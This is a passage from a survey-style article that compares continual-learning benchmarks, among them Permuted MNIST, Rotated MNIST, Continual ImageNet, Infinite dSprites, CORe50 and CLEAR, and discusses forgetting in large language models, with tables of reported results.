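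SingularClip had higher online accuracy than resetting the network on all five tests, including Permuted MNIST with 100 tasks. Resetting prevented almost all loss of plasticity, but it did worst when a network could not learn a task in time, such as when learning random labels for photographs. The CIFAR-10 version of that test allowed only 40 weight updates per task, compared with 200 per task in Permuted MNIST. A new network is therefore a stronger baseline when each task allows enough updates to learn it from scratch, and a claim of success on long Permuted MNIST should include a comparison with one.

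Earlier permutations could in principle be very useful for learning later ones. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner with unlimited memory and computing power that stores all the images and labels from the first task. If the same images return with their pixels in a new order, the learner only has to work out that order, then match each image to its stored copy and look up the label. There are 784! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 6,400 bits, or 800 bytes. A standard network with 1,000 units in its first layer has to adjust 784,000 weights in that layer. The learner might recognise many images before it knows the order, because shuffling the pixels doesn't change their brightness values. Standard networks don't work this way, so how much past experience helps on this test depends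 on the learner as well as the tasks.

### Permutations that return

Kumar and colleagues, three of whom also proposed L2 Init, designed a version of Permuted MNIST in which some old knowledge becomes useful again. The first permutation returns in every other task, and each of the others appears only once, as in 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4. They also shuffled the ten labels in each task to reduce transfer between permutations.

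The test had 100 permutations with 400 images each. At every step, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units trained on 16 images from the current task and 16 from a memory of earlier examples. The score was average online accuracy over the whole sequence, so retaining the first permutation could raise it directly, while retaining any other could help only through transfer.

Kumar and colleagues first compared two networks, one with a memory of 1 million examples and one with a memory of 1,000. Each task lasted 2,000 steps, long enough for the networks to see every image about 80 times and learn the task completely. The network with the small memory forgot the second permutation much faster, but the two had similar average accuracy.

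The small memory didn't need a special rule for choosing what to keep. Both memories held a random sample of everything the network had seen. Because the first permutation made up half of the sequence, about 500 of the 1,000 places would hold examples of it by the end, and each of the other permutations would have about five.

They then took the network with the large memory and erased its weights and memory after every task, so it had to relearn the first permutation each time. This lowered average accuracy when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but made only a slight difference when they lasted 20,000. To see why, suppose that relearning takes 1,000 steps at an average accuracy of 60 per cent, and that accuracy is 100 per cent from then on. Forgetting then lowers average accuracy by 20 points on a task of 2,000 steps, but by only 2 points on one of 20,000.

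Finally, Kumar and colleagues shrank the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10, keeping the longer tasks. Resetting became the better strategy as the networks got smaller. With ten units per layer, accuracy declined over the sequence unless the network was reset. They conclude that forgetting can help when computing power is limited, because a small network can't remember everything and still learn.

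Their use of replay may exaggerate this effect. Half of every training batch came from the memory, so the networks without resets kept training on permutations that would never return. A small network that replayed only the first permutation might have done better than either alternative, although this would require knowing which permutation to keep.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a learner should aim for the best average performance on the data it receives, within a limit on computing power. Forgetting then matters only if the lost knowledge will be needed again and takes a long time to relearn. By this standard, long Permuted MNIST correctly omits tests on old permutations, but it can't show whether a method would keep knowledge that becomes useful again.

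One weakness of the standard is that an average gives little weight to rare events. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that detects credit-card fraud. The system can safely forget fraud techniques that have become obsolete, but missing one that returns once in ten years could be very costly, and nobody may know in advance which ones will return.

### New inputs and new labels

Permuted MNIST changes the inputs and keeps the labels, while random-label tests do the opposite. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) uses both kinds of test, and its random-label MNIST test uses 1,200 images. The paper also describes a milder test in which whole classes swap labels, so that all the cat images might be labeled as ships.

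Kastner and colleagues distinguish these tests by what the network has to relearn. They say a new pixel order requires new features, whereas a network given random labels can keep its features and relearn only the last layer. The claim about random labels is true when whole classes exchange labels, but when each image gets its own label, two images of a 7 may need different answers. Their MNIST network has one hidden layer of only 256 units, probably too few for the last layer alone to fit any labelling of 2,048 images. In principle, a network can adapt to shuffled pixels by changing only its first-layer weights, but in this network those weights determine all the features.

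Two papers from 2026 suggest that the same method can do best on both kinds of test. SingularClip came first on all five of Kastner and colleagues' tests, which covered shuffled pixels, random labels and new classes of photographs. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) proposes methods that keep layers from stretching or shrinking signals too much. They came first on random labels, shuffled pixels and exchanged class labels, though by a smaller margin on the last. But in both papers the winner was the paper's own method, so the results give little evidence about whether existing methods would rank in the same order on both kinds of test.

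Other results differ clearly between tests. In Liu and Mou's experiments, L2 regularisation preserved most of the accuracy on shuffled letters, but on random-label MNIST the same type of network lost accuracy as fast with it as without it. The step size was ten times smaller for the shuffled letters, which may have made that test easier. Continual backpropagation performed best in Dohare and colleagues' experiment but had low accuracy on Razavi Rohani and colleagues' random-label tests.

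Lillo and Cheney provide the numbers for a closer comparison. They tested a full network, one that loses units during training and one that gains them. They also tried the growing network with a different activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. This function, Randomized Smooth-Leaky, still passes on a gradient when the sum is negative. The table shows average online accuracy in per cent, with the pruned and growing networks limited to 20 per cent of the full network's adjustable hidden units:

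| Network | Permuted MNIST | Random-label MNIST | Random-label CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 85.9 | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Full | 81.5 | 48.7 | 57.5 |
| Growing, with Smooth-Leaky | 75.1 | 72.1 | 94.4 |
| Growing | 71.5 | 16.3 | 13.5 |

Pruning comes first and plain growth last on all three tests, but the order of the two networks in between depends on the test. The full network leads the growing Smooth-Leaky network by 6 points on permutations and trails it by 23 and 37 points on the two random-label tests. The size of this reversal is uncertain, because the full network's random-label scores have margins of 13 and 15 points. Lillo and Cheney also used one fixed learning rate per test for the full network but chose the best of three rates for the other networks.

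The gap between the best and worst networks is also much larger on the two random-label tests, at 78 and 84 points, than on permutations, where it is 14 points. Long Permuted MNIST may therefore make a serious weakness look minor.

A fairer comparison changes only the activation function and chooses the learning rate separately for each version. Replacing rectified linear units with Smooth-Leaky changed average accuracy by the following number of points:

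| Network | Permuted MNIST | Random-label MNIST | Random-label CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +5.4 | +57.1 | +67.3 |
| Growing | +4.8 | +61.4 | +81.6 |
| Pruned | −0.7 | −2.3 | +1.4 |

Judged by Permuted MNIST alone, the new function seems to bring a modest improvement. But on random labels, unless the network is pruned, it mostly fails without the function and mostly succeeds with it.

Lillo and Cheney attribute the success of pruning to keeping units that already work well together. But their pruning method also returns the surviving weights to earlier values after each round, so part of its lead may come from restoring the network's ability to learn. The method did less well on a single-headed version of Split CIFAR-100, where the pruned network averaged 24.4 per cent, behind the full network at 28.5 and the growing Smooth-Leaky network at 36.2. The photographs in that test keep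 their normal pixel order, so features learned from earlier classes can help with later ones, and discarding them can do more harm.

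## Synthetic tests with related tasks

Random permutations remove most of the edges, textures and outlines that one task could share with the next. Several artificial tests keep these shared features, and the researcher still decides how the tasks differ, how many there are and when to switch between them.

### Turning the digits

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran Rotated MNIST alongside Permuted MNIST, with 20 tasks in each. Each Rotated MNIST task turns every digit by one fixed angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and the network sees 1,000 images per task, once each. A 4 turned by 30 degrees still looks much like a 4 turned by 20, so what the network learns at one angle can help at another. Because of this resemblance, Rotated MNIST meets the one requirement on Farquhar and Gal's list that Permuted MNIST fails.

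Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used both tests to evaluate gradient episodic memory (GEM), which stores some images from each task. Before each update, GEM calculates the gradient g for the new images and a gradient gₖ for the stored images of every earlier task k. If the dot product g·gₖ is negative, the step would raise the loss on task k, so GEM replaces g with the closest vector that has no negative dot product with any gₖ. For example, if g = (1, −2) and the only old gradient is (1, 1), their dot product is −1, and GEM uses (1.5, −1.5), whose dot product with (1, 1) is zero. The rule allows the loss on old tasks to fall, so training on later tasks can improve performance on earlier ones.

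The table gives average accuracy on the rotated digits in per cent, with backward transfer in points in brackets:

| Method | One pass per task | Two passes | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 53 (−8) | 49 (−25) | 43 (−40) |
| EWC | 55 (−19) | 59 (−17) | 61 (−11) |
| Separate first layer for each task | 76 (−2) | 72 (−11) | 59 (−28) |
| GEM | 86 (+5) | 88 (+2) | 89 (−2) |
| All tasks mixed together | 83 | 87 | 89 |

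After one pass through the data, GEM's backward transfer was positive, meaning that learning new angles made the network better at old ones. But its memory held 5,120 images, a large share of the 20,000 in the sequence. With plain training, extra passes made the final result worse. Judging by the scores, they raised accuracy on each angle just after training from about 61 per cent to 81, but increased forgetting by more.

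The test was not easy, even though its tasks resemble one another. Plain training averaged 53 per cent accuracy after one pass, compared with 60 on the permutations. These figures don't show which test is harder, because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned the learning rate separately for each test, and the two rates differ tenfold.

Rotation can produce only a limited number of distinct tasks. Twenty angles spread evenly over 180 degrees are about 9 degrees apart, and hundreds of angles would produce nearly identical tasks. Large rotations also create conflicting labels, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The tasks also never introduce a new kind of object.

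### Shuffling the middle of a photograph

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, control the resemblance between tasks differently, by shuffling the pixels in a central square of each CIFAR-10 image. These images are colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels wide. The square is 16, 24 or 32 pixels a side, which is 25, 56 or 100 per cent of the image. With the two smaller squares, the border stays in place, so the tasks share some visual content. Each sequence has ten tasks with the same ten outputs, and the network is ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers.

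They use this test to ask when a learner should retain old tasks. Like Kumar and colleagues, they score average performance on whatever task is current. They compare two learners that make the same number of weight updates. The joint learner keeps its weights and trains on a mixture of the current task and all earlier ones. The independent learner starts each task from new random weights and trains only on that task.

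The joint learner usually has a head start, but it may end up with a compromise that suits the current task less well. Lanzillota and colleagues call the difference in final error the instability, which is positive when the joint learner ends up worse. They call the average extra error before a learner reaches its final level its transient error. Then

advantage of joint learning = independent learner's transient error − joint learner's transient error − instability

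The head start matters less as tasks get longer, while the instability stays. If the instability is positive, there is a critical task length beyond which retaining old tasks does more harm than good:

critical length = (independent learner's total extra error − joint learner's total extra error) / instability

Suppose the independent learner makes 300 extra errors over all updates and the joint learner makes 60, but the joint learner's final error rate is 2 percentage points higher. The critical length is then (300 − 60) / 0.02 = 12,000 updates. Retention leads to fewer total errors than starting again only on tasks shorter than this.

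On the photographs, shuffling more pixels or making the tasks longer reduced the advantage of joint learning. The measured instability was −0.021 for the 16-pixel square and 0.001 for the full shuffle, with a margin of 0.004. But even when every pixel moved, the joint learner ended up about as accurate on the current task as a learner that had started afresh. When the researchers instead gave half the training images new random labels, the joint learner ended up 14 points less accurate than the fresh one.

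This agrees with their theory for linear models, in which the instability is exactly zero if one set of weights solves every task. In a large network, one set of weights may be able to solve ten permutations. If so, permutations rarely create a trade-off between retaining old tasks and adapting to new ones, and testing that trade-off requires either conflicting tasks or a much smaller network, like those for which Kumar and colleagues found that resetting worked better.

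How much a learner should retain also depends on how the tasks change over time. In a simulation where the best weights drifted at random, Lanzillota and colleagues calculated that a learner should train on the 173 most recent tasks if each task lasted one update, 17 if it lasted ten, 2 if it lasted 100 and 1 if it lasted 1,000.

The test with partly shuffled photographs doesn't measure how well a network remembers old tasks, and Lanzillota and colleagues limit their argument to cases where only current performance matters. Shuffling a larger square also makes each task harder for a convolutional network, so the three versions differ in how difficult their tasks are as well as in how similar the tasks are to each other.

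### New pairs of real objects

Continual ImageNet, which Dohare and colleagues built from 1,000 classes of labelled photographs, changes the classes from task to task, whereas rotated digits and shuffled photographs keep the same ten throughout. Each task is to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, and the next might use stop signs and school buses. About half a million pairs are possible, so the sequence can run for thousands of tasks without repeating one.

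In an earlier paper on the same experiment, Sutton, Dohare and their co-authors describe shrinking the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and taking 600 training images and 100 test images from each class. A network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers trains for 250 passes through the 1,200 training images, then classifies the 200 test images. When the classes change, the researchers set the weights leading to the two outputs to zero and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

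Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With L2 regularisation, the network kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Shrink and Perturb also worked well, and continual backpropagation worked best. All three methods had also reduced or prevented the decline on permuted digits, so the loss of plasticity on permuted digits is not due only to meaningless images or fully connected networks.

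Natural photographs let a network reuse general visual features, which may be why accuracy often rose over the first few tasks. But Continual ImageNet doesn't measure retention. Each of the 1,000 classes appears about four times on average across 2,000 two-class tasks, but nobody checks whether the network still recognises it between appearances. Resetting the outputs also signals that the task has changed and removes the competition between old and new labels that makes single-headed Split MNIST hard. Sutton, Dohare and their co-authors concede that the reset is "not ideal for studying plasticity" but kept it because it is close to standard practice.

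Some pairs of classes are also easier to tell apart than others, so the difficulty is constant only on average. The researchers therefore plotted accuracy in blocks of 50 tasks and averaged it over 30 runs. The sequence also takes a lot of computation. At 250 passes per task, the network processes 600 million images over 2,000 tasks, compared with 48 million for Dohare and colleagues' 800 permutations.

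### From simple datasets to complex ones and back

*From MNIST to ImageNet and Back* (2023) presents two benchmarks that draw tasks from six image datasets and order them by difficulty, either from simple to complex or from complex to simple. If a method can build on earlier tasks, starting with the easy ones might help, as in a school curriculum. Popular continual-learning methods performed poorly, forgot a great deal and made little use of the order.

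Sequences of different datasets are closer to the variety of real data than permutations are, but their tasks differ in difficulty. If accuracy drops when a network moves from handwriting to photographs, part of the drop comes from the harder images. Training a separate network on each dataset alone shows how large that part is.

Lanzillota and colleagues made this comparison on five unrelated collections of photographs, showing cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets. They reduced each collection to 30 classes and used the same 30 outputs for every collection, so one output might stand for an aircraft in one task and a dish in another. The independent learner averaged 47 per cent on the current task and the joint learner averaged 43. The joint learner divided the same training effort among all the collections, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, using real photographs does not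 guarantee useful transfer between tasks.

### Endless shapes that move and turn

Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023), in *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, wanted a test that could continue for hundreds of tasks and still have something general to learn. Their program draws new two-dimensional shapes as follows:

1. It picks a random number of corners and spaces them evenly around a circle.
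2. It moves each corner by a random amount, both along the circle and towards or away from its centre.
3. It joins the corners with either straight lines or a smooth curve.
4. It centres the shape, scales it to a standard size and paints one half black, so that its orientation is always visible.

The program then draws each shape in every combination of five sizes, five angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, which makes 5⁴ = 625 images per shape. In the main experiment, each task introduces ten new shapes, with 6,000 images for training, 150 for validation and 100 for testing. The sequence of 500 tasks is class-incremental, so by the end the network has to choose among 5,000 shapes with no task label.

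Permuted MNIST keeps the same digits and applies a new transformation to them in every task. In Infinite dSprites, the shapes are always new, but they move, turn and change size in the same ways. A network that has learned how one shape looks when turned can therefore use that knowledge for all later shapes.

Standard methods did not exploit this. Most used a ResNet-18 and trained on each task until they stopped improving. With EWC, synaptic intelligence and Learning without Forgetting, accuracy on all tasks so far fell rapidly after only ten tasks. Dziadzio and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths for the last two methods, but the choice made no difference.

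Replay stayed accurate for longer, but even with a memory of 20,000 images, accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks. By the end, the memory held only about four of the roughly 600 training images of each shape. Dark experience replay with 5,000 images did better than simple replay with a memory of the same size, but its accuracy had fallen to 40 per cent after 200 tasks. A larger memory would delay the decline, but with a fixed amount of computation the network could revisit only a small part of the stored images.

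They also tested Learning to Prompt, which leaves a large pre-trained image model unchanged and learns a small set of extra inputs for it. Its accuracy was below 60 per cent on the first task, even after 20 passes, and then fell. Much of its low score therefore reflects difficulty learning the shapes at all, since they look nothing like the photographs used to train the model.

Dziadzio and colleagues argue that these methods fail because a classifier uses the same weights to store what each shape looks like and how any shape can be moved and turned. Their method, disentangled continual learning, keeps the two separate. A memory holds one picture of every shape at the standard size, angle and position. A network estimates the size, angle and position of the shape in a new image. The program then uses these estimates to standardize the image and chooses the stored picture that differs least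 from it, pixel by pixel.

For example, if the image shows a shape turned by 90 degrees and moved to the left, the program turns it back, moves it to the centre and looks for a match. To learn a new shape, the method only has to store another picture, which can't overwrite the old ones. The network estimates how a shape has been moved, and this problem stays the same from task to task. Its accuracy improved over the sequence.

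After 200 tasks, the researchers tested the network on shapes it had never seen. They added one picture of each to the memory and did no further training. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Pictures in memory | 10 new shapes | 100 new shapes | 1,000 new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes only | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| New shapes and the 2,000 from training | 96 | 95 | 93 |

These results are strong evidence that the network learned how shapes move rather than just memorising particular shapes. They also show that thousands of shapes are distinct enough to tell apart, so similarity between shapes does not explain why the other methods failed.

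However, the experiment does not compare the methods on equal terms. During training, the new method received the true size, angle and position of the shape in every image and a standard picture of every shape, while the standard methods received only images and labels. The new method also assumes that shapes vary only in size, angle and position. Dziadzio and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and acknowledge that real data rarely come with such information.

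They did test a network that also had one stored picture per shape but learned to ignore size, angle and position instead of estimating them. Its accuracy declined, though more slowly than with plain training, so stored pictures alone are not enough. But this network didn't receive the true positions either, so we can't tell how much of the new method's success comes from its design and how much from the extra information.

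Infinite dSprites fixes several faults of Permuted MNIST. Its tasks share a structure worth learning, the learner must choose among old and new classes together, and the sequence can be as long as a researcher wants. However, its images show only flat shapes that vary in four known ways. On average, 96 per cent of a shape's possible images are in the training set, so ordinary test accuracy mostly measures memory, and the experiment with unseen shapes is the better test of generalisation. The growing number of classes also makes later tests harder, even for a learner that forgets nothing. Researchers could measure how much of the decline in accuracy this explains by training a network on all the shapes at once.

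### Losses without any change

When data arrive as a sequence of tasks, they usually change from one task to the next, and the learner can access only one piece at a time. *Chunking* (Lee and Storkey, 2023) separates these two difficulties by dividing a dataset into equal chunks, each with the same number of images from every class. A network trains on one chunk after another and can't return to earlier ones, but the kind of data never changes.

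They trained a ResNet-18 with DER++, the replay method that also stores output scores, in three ways: on all the data at once, on ten chunks without any change, and on ten tasks that each brought new classes. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives final accuracy:

| Dataset | All data at once | Ten chunks, no change | Ten tasks, new classes | Share of the loss without change |
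|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 50% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.6% | 50.5% | 39.0% | 47% |

On CIFAR-100, the total drop was 20.7 points with new classes and 10.4 points when the classes stayed the same. About half the drop therefore came from receiving the data in pieces.

That share applies to a method that handles new classes fairly well. Plain training did about as well as the continual-learning methods on unchanging chunks. If a network trained this way could classify only the latest ten classes when the classes changed, its accuracy would be at most 10 per cent, and chunking would account for only about a sixth of its loss. Chunking therefore accounts for a larger share of the loss as methods get better at handling change.

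Smaller chunks reduced accuracy more. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 73 per cent when the network trained on all 50,000 images together and about 45 per cent with chunks of 1,000. The network learned each chunk perfectly, but its accuracy on those images soon dropped to what it achieved on images it had never seen. Lee and Storkey call this forgetting. It is milder than the catastrophic forgetting on Permuted MNIST, because the network lost what it had memorised about particular images while its accuracy on new images kept rising.

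None of the continual-learning methods they tested did clearly better than plain training on these chunks, except when the chunks were so small that a replay memory of 500 images was a substantial addition. A simple change helped more. Lee and Storkey saved the weights at the end of each chunk and used their average for testing:

average weights after k chunks = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

With the smallest chunks, this raised accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on Tiny ImageNet. It also helped when the tasks introduced new classes, raising the accuracy of four replay-based methods by 6 to 12 points on average, though it lowered accuracy in a few cases.

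Full-size Permuted MNIST can't reveal this problem. Each task contains all 60,000 training images, so without the shuffling the network would just make more passes through the same dataset. A method can therefore score well on permutations without being able to combine knowledge from partial data, an ability a real learner would also need. Infinite dSprites gives the network only part of the data at a time, but each part also brings new classes, so a fall in accuracy combines the losses from both. A second run that spread all 5,000 shapes evenly over the 500 stages would separate them. Lee and Storkey's results suggest that any test that changes the data distribution should include such a control.

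### Comparing the tests

The table describes each test in its usual form, with the chunked data as a control:

| Test | How alike the tasks are | Shared outputs | Length | Possible transfer | Retention scored | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | Same digits, unrelated pixel orders | Usually | 2–20 tasks | Little | Yes | Very low |
| Long Permuted MNIST | Same digits, unrelated pixel orders | Yes | Hundreds of tasks | Little | No | Low to moderate |
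| Rotated MNIST | Same digits at different angles | Yes | About 20 tasks | Between similar angles | Yes | Very low |
| Partly permuted CIFAR-10 | Depends on the size of the square | Yes | 10 tasks | More with a small square | No | Moderate |
| Continual ImageNet | Different objects in natural photographs | Reset for each task | 2,000 tasks or more | General visual features | No | High |
| Simple-to-complex datasets | Varies from task to task | – | Tasks from six datasets | From easy tasks to hard ones, or the reverse | Yes | – |
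| Infinite dSprites | New shapes, same movements | Yes, with more classes over time | 500 tasks, with no upper limit | How shapes move and turn | Yes | High |
| Chunked data | Same kind of data throughout | Yes | 10–50 chunks | From every chunk to the next | Through final accuracy | Moderate |

Rotated MNIST takes as little computing time as Permuted MNIST. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, plain training on all 20 tasks took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor for either test. The particular advantage of Permuted MNIST is its unlimited supply of equally hard tasks, which makes a decline in learning easy to trace to earlier training. To reach the same conclusion with Continual ImageNet, researchers must average over many pairs of classes, and with Infinite dSprites they must also allow for the growing number of shapes.

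This combination is most useful for experiments that need many runs. Sutton, Dohare and their co-authors first demonstrated loss of plasticity on Continual ImageNet, then moved to permuted digits to try many more variations. Permuted MNIST also quickly reveals when a new method fails. A method that passes still needs testing on related tasks to show whether it can use what it has learned.

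## Tests built from real change and tests for language models

In the synthetic tests, a program determines how one task differs from the next. For other tests, researchers capture real changes by filming objects in several places or sorting photographs by date. More recently, researchers have built tests that give a language model a series of related problems and measure whether it gets better at them.

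### Household objects filmed in 11 sessions

Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) presented *CORe50*, a collection of videos made specifically for continual learning, with robot vision as one intended use. It covers 50 household objects, five from each of ten categories. Each object appears in 11 videos of about 15 seconds, with different backgrounds and lighting. *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (2020) reports a total of 164,866 images. A network has to name either the object's category or, in a harder version of the task, the individual object.

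*Continuous Learning Benchmarks*, a web page by the creators of CORe50, describes three ways to present the videos:

- **New instances:** every stage shows the same classes in new poses and surroundings.
- **New classes:** every stage adds objects that the network has not met.
- **New instances and classes:** a stage may contain new views of known objects, new objects or both.

Presenting new instances is closest to Permuted MNIST, because the labels stay the same and only the images change. But a cup has the same shape outdoors as indoors, so earlier views can help the network recognize it in later ones. Earlier views can also cause confident mistakes, a possibility Farquhar and Gal wanted tests to include.

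Sessions 3, 7 and 10 serve only for testing, according to *Learning Novel Objects Continually Through Curiosity* (2021). The network therefore has to recognise objects in surroundings it has never trained on. The usual Permuted MNIST scores don't measure anything comparable.

The test set contains every class from the beginning. When new classes arrive in stages, a perfect learner that has been trained on ten of the 50 objects can score only about 20 per cent. All models therefore score very low at first, and their scores rise partly because new classes have been added to the training data. To measure forgetting, researchers also need the accuracy on the classes seen so far.

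CORe50 lets researchers study forgetting with real objects, although the people who made the videos still chose the backgrounds and lighting.

### Ten years of photographs

In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) used natural changes in photographs over time. They sorted 7.8 million photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 by date and divided them into 11 equal periods. Over those years laptops changed shape, and "camera" came to include phone cameras. The network has to recognise ten subjects, such as computers, buses, sweaters and cosplay (dressing up as fictional characters), or assign the image to an 11th class for everything else.

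Lin and colleagues found the images with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. In each period they took the 0.1 per cent of photographs that best matched each class. About a fifth were wrong, so at least three people checked every image. This left 300 labelled images per class in each of the last ten periods. Selecting only the closest matches may have left out unusual examples and made the change over time look smaller than it was.

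Lin and colleagues argue that a system in use always works on data from after its training, so the test should do the same. They train on one period and test on the next. In the notation of the accuracy matrix, with N periods,

next-period accuracy = [R(1,2) + R(2,3) + … + R(N−1,N)] / (N − 1)

These entries lie just above the diagonal. They are near chance on Permuted MNIST, but on CLEAR they measure how well learning carries over into the near future. After each test, the test images become the next training set, so researchers don't have to set aside separate test images. But this leaves them no unused images from old periods to measure forgetting.

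Lin and colleagues therefore also ran a conventional version, with 70 per cent of each period's images for training and 30 per cent for testing. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns use features from a network that had already trained on 700,000 unlabelled photographs from the earliest period:

| Method | Same period | Next period | Earlier periods | Same period, pretrained | Next period, pretrained |
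|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 76.6 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 77.8 | 75.7 | 79.6 | 91.6 | 90.7 |
| Replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| New network trained on stored images | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 85.5 | 85.0 |

Testing a model on the period it was trained on overstates its accuracy on the next period by one or two percentage points, and the gap grows for later periods. One classifier trained on the first period scored 90 per cent on that period and 82 per cent on the tenth. Training on all of a period's images, as the streaming version allows, raised EWC's next-period accuracy from 74.3 to 77.1 per cent.

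The networks did about as well on earlier periods as on the current one, so forgetting was not the main difficulty. Some forgetting may still have occurred, because later networks had trained for longer, and general improvement can hide the loss of particular knowledge. The experiments also lack a comparison with plain training without stored images, which would show how much the methods reduced forgetting.

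Starting from scratch worked poorly on CLEAR, although a learner loses little by doing so on permuted tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the gradual change in the photographs, which keeps earlier learning useful. Recent images were also more useful than old ones. When the classifier with pretrained features learned only from images stored in a memory, filling that memory mostly with recent images instead of a random sample of past ones raised its accuracy on the next period from 88.8 to 90.4 per cent.

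Pretraining added about 14 points, while EWC, Learning without Forgetting and replay differed by less than two. The comparison isn't controlled, because the pretrained network was also larger (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18). Even so, a ranking of methods on networks trained from scratch may matter little to someone who starts with a good pretrained model.

### Problems without fixed classes

CORe50 and CLEAR still require one label per image from a fixed list, and their data arrive in separate stages. In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) use examples rather than experiments to argue that methods developed for such tests may fail on other problems.

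One example is recognising facial expressions from 12 muscle regions, each either active or inactive, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. With 32 regions, there would be about 4.3 billion. A replay method that stores typical examples of each class can't work if nearly every expression is its own class.

Another example is a robot arm whose hand must stay on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid collisions. Even the small weight changes that EWC allows may move the hand off the surface, so the robot could become unsafe while its average error stays low.

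The most direct challenge to Permuted MNIST is the example of a robot that pushes boxes. The robot must push through a box's centre of mass to keep the box from turning. The centre depends on the contents and can lie anywhere within a range, so the problem doesn't divide into separate tasks with clear endings, as Permuted MNIST does. If the robot has handled only a few boxes of some kind, its first answers for them will be crude. Some forgetting is then desirable, because protecting those answers would prevent the robot from improving them.

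Mitchell and colleagues also ask what a learner should remember. In the computer game *StarCraft II*, players build walls to guard against an early attack, which rarely happens because the walls are there. Examples stored from games between good players would include few such attacks, even though the threat affects every game. Storing examples may therefore miss the most useful knowledge, and a test that scores only the labels of old images can't detect this.

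They recommend describing how the data change over time and testing methods on the same data in different orders, because many methods are sensitive to the order. This sensitivity is easy to overlook on Permuted MNIST, where random permutations make the order unimportant on average.

### How much pretrained models forget

Large language models train in several stages on very different data. They first learn to predict huge amounts of text, then learn from examples of good answers, and later from rewards. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that this process could not work if each stage erased much of what the model had already learned.

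Lampinen gives two main reasons why it works. First, tasks interfere less in larger networks, partly because their gradients overlap less in wide layers, as in Goldfarb and Hand's account of permutations. Second, pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. Standard techniques such as normalisation and shrinking the weights also help, including against the loss of plasticity seen in small networks. Lampinen concludes that research on small networks and long task sequences concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

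Lampinen considers cumulative learning, in which tasks help one another, the weakest point now. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. A language model can learn a new task from examples in its input, but no general method makes that skill available later. The model can write notes, retrieve documents or train on its own earlier answers, but none of these can absorb an unlimited amount of experience.

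The success of staged training is good evidence that developers can manage interference when they control the data and its order, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone updates the model later. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* cites work in which mixing in old examples preserved a language model's abilities through successive rounds of training, while leaving them out caused catastrophic forgetting. Diao and colleagues also found that scores on general tests fell after ordinary training on mathematics.

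In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report similar concerns from a seminar of 23 researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in October 2025. The participants agreed that model size and pretraining change the balance between retention and plasticity. But they said that adapting a large model often causes catastrophic forgetting, and that nobody has systematically established when size alone is enough. Joost van de Weijer, one of the participants, described image generators that forgot even after very small updates.

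Part of the disagreement is about how to measure forgetting. Lampinen points to studies in which the hidden layers kept much of their information about old tasks, so retraining the output layer recovered the lost performance. At Dagstuhl, Gido van de Ven argued that the loss in hidden layers looks small only in absolute terms. Suppose training on a task raises the accuracy that a network's features allow from 70 to 75 per cent, and later training lowers it to 70.5. The loss is only 4.5 points, but it is 90 per cent of what the network gained from the task. By that measure, van de Ven and his co-workers found forgetting in the hidden layers about as severe as at the output. This kind of forgetting also slows the accumulation of knowledge that Lampinen considers most important.

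Forgetting is also harder to find in a large model. A researcher can retest a model on ten permutations in seconds, but a language model has far more abilities than any set of tests covers, and testing it thoroughly may take more resources than the update. The participants suggested looking for signs of forgetting in the weights or internal features, then testing only the abilities at risk.

They called for benchmarks that go beyond synthetic task sequences. Their proposed subjects include adapting to one person over time, interaction among several agents, models that improve themselves, and removing private or dangerous knowledge. Such benchmarks should also limit computation, because otherwise a method can win by retraining on everything. Christopher Kanan suggested measuring retained ability and forward transfer per unit of computation.

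Some tests of this kind already exist. Darshan Patil presented CoPeP, which updates protein models as biologists add to the databases they learn from. Models given continued training could predict proteins better than conventionally trained ones, and several continual-learning methods did better still. Martin Mundt described language models trained on books spanning 250 years. Language and society changed so much over that time that a model has to revise old knowledge as well as add to it, whereas in the usual Permuted MNIST old knowledge never becomes wrong.

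### Learning in the context, in notes or in the weights

A language model can also use new information without changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning:

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
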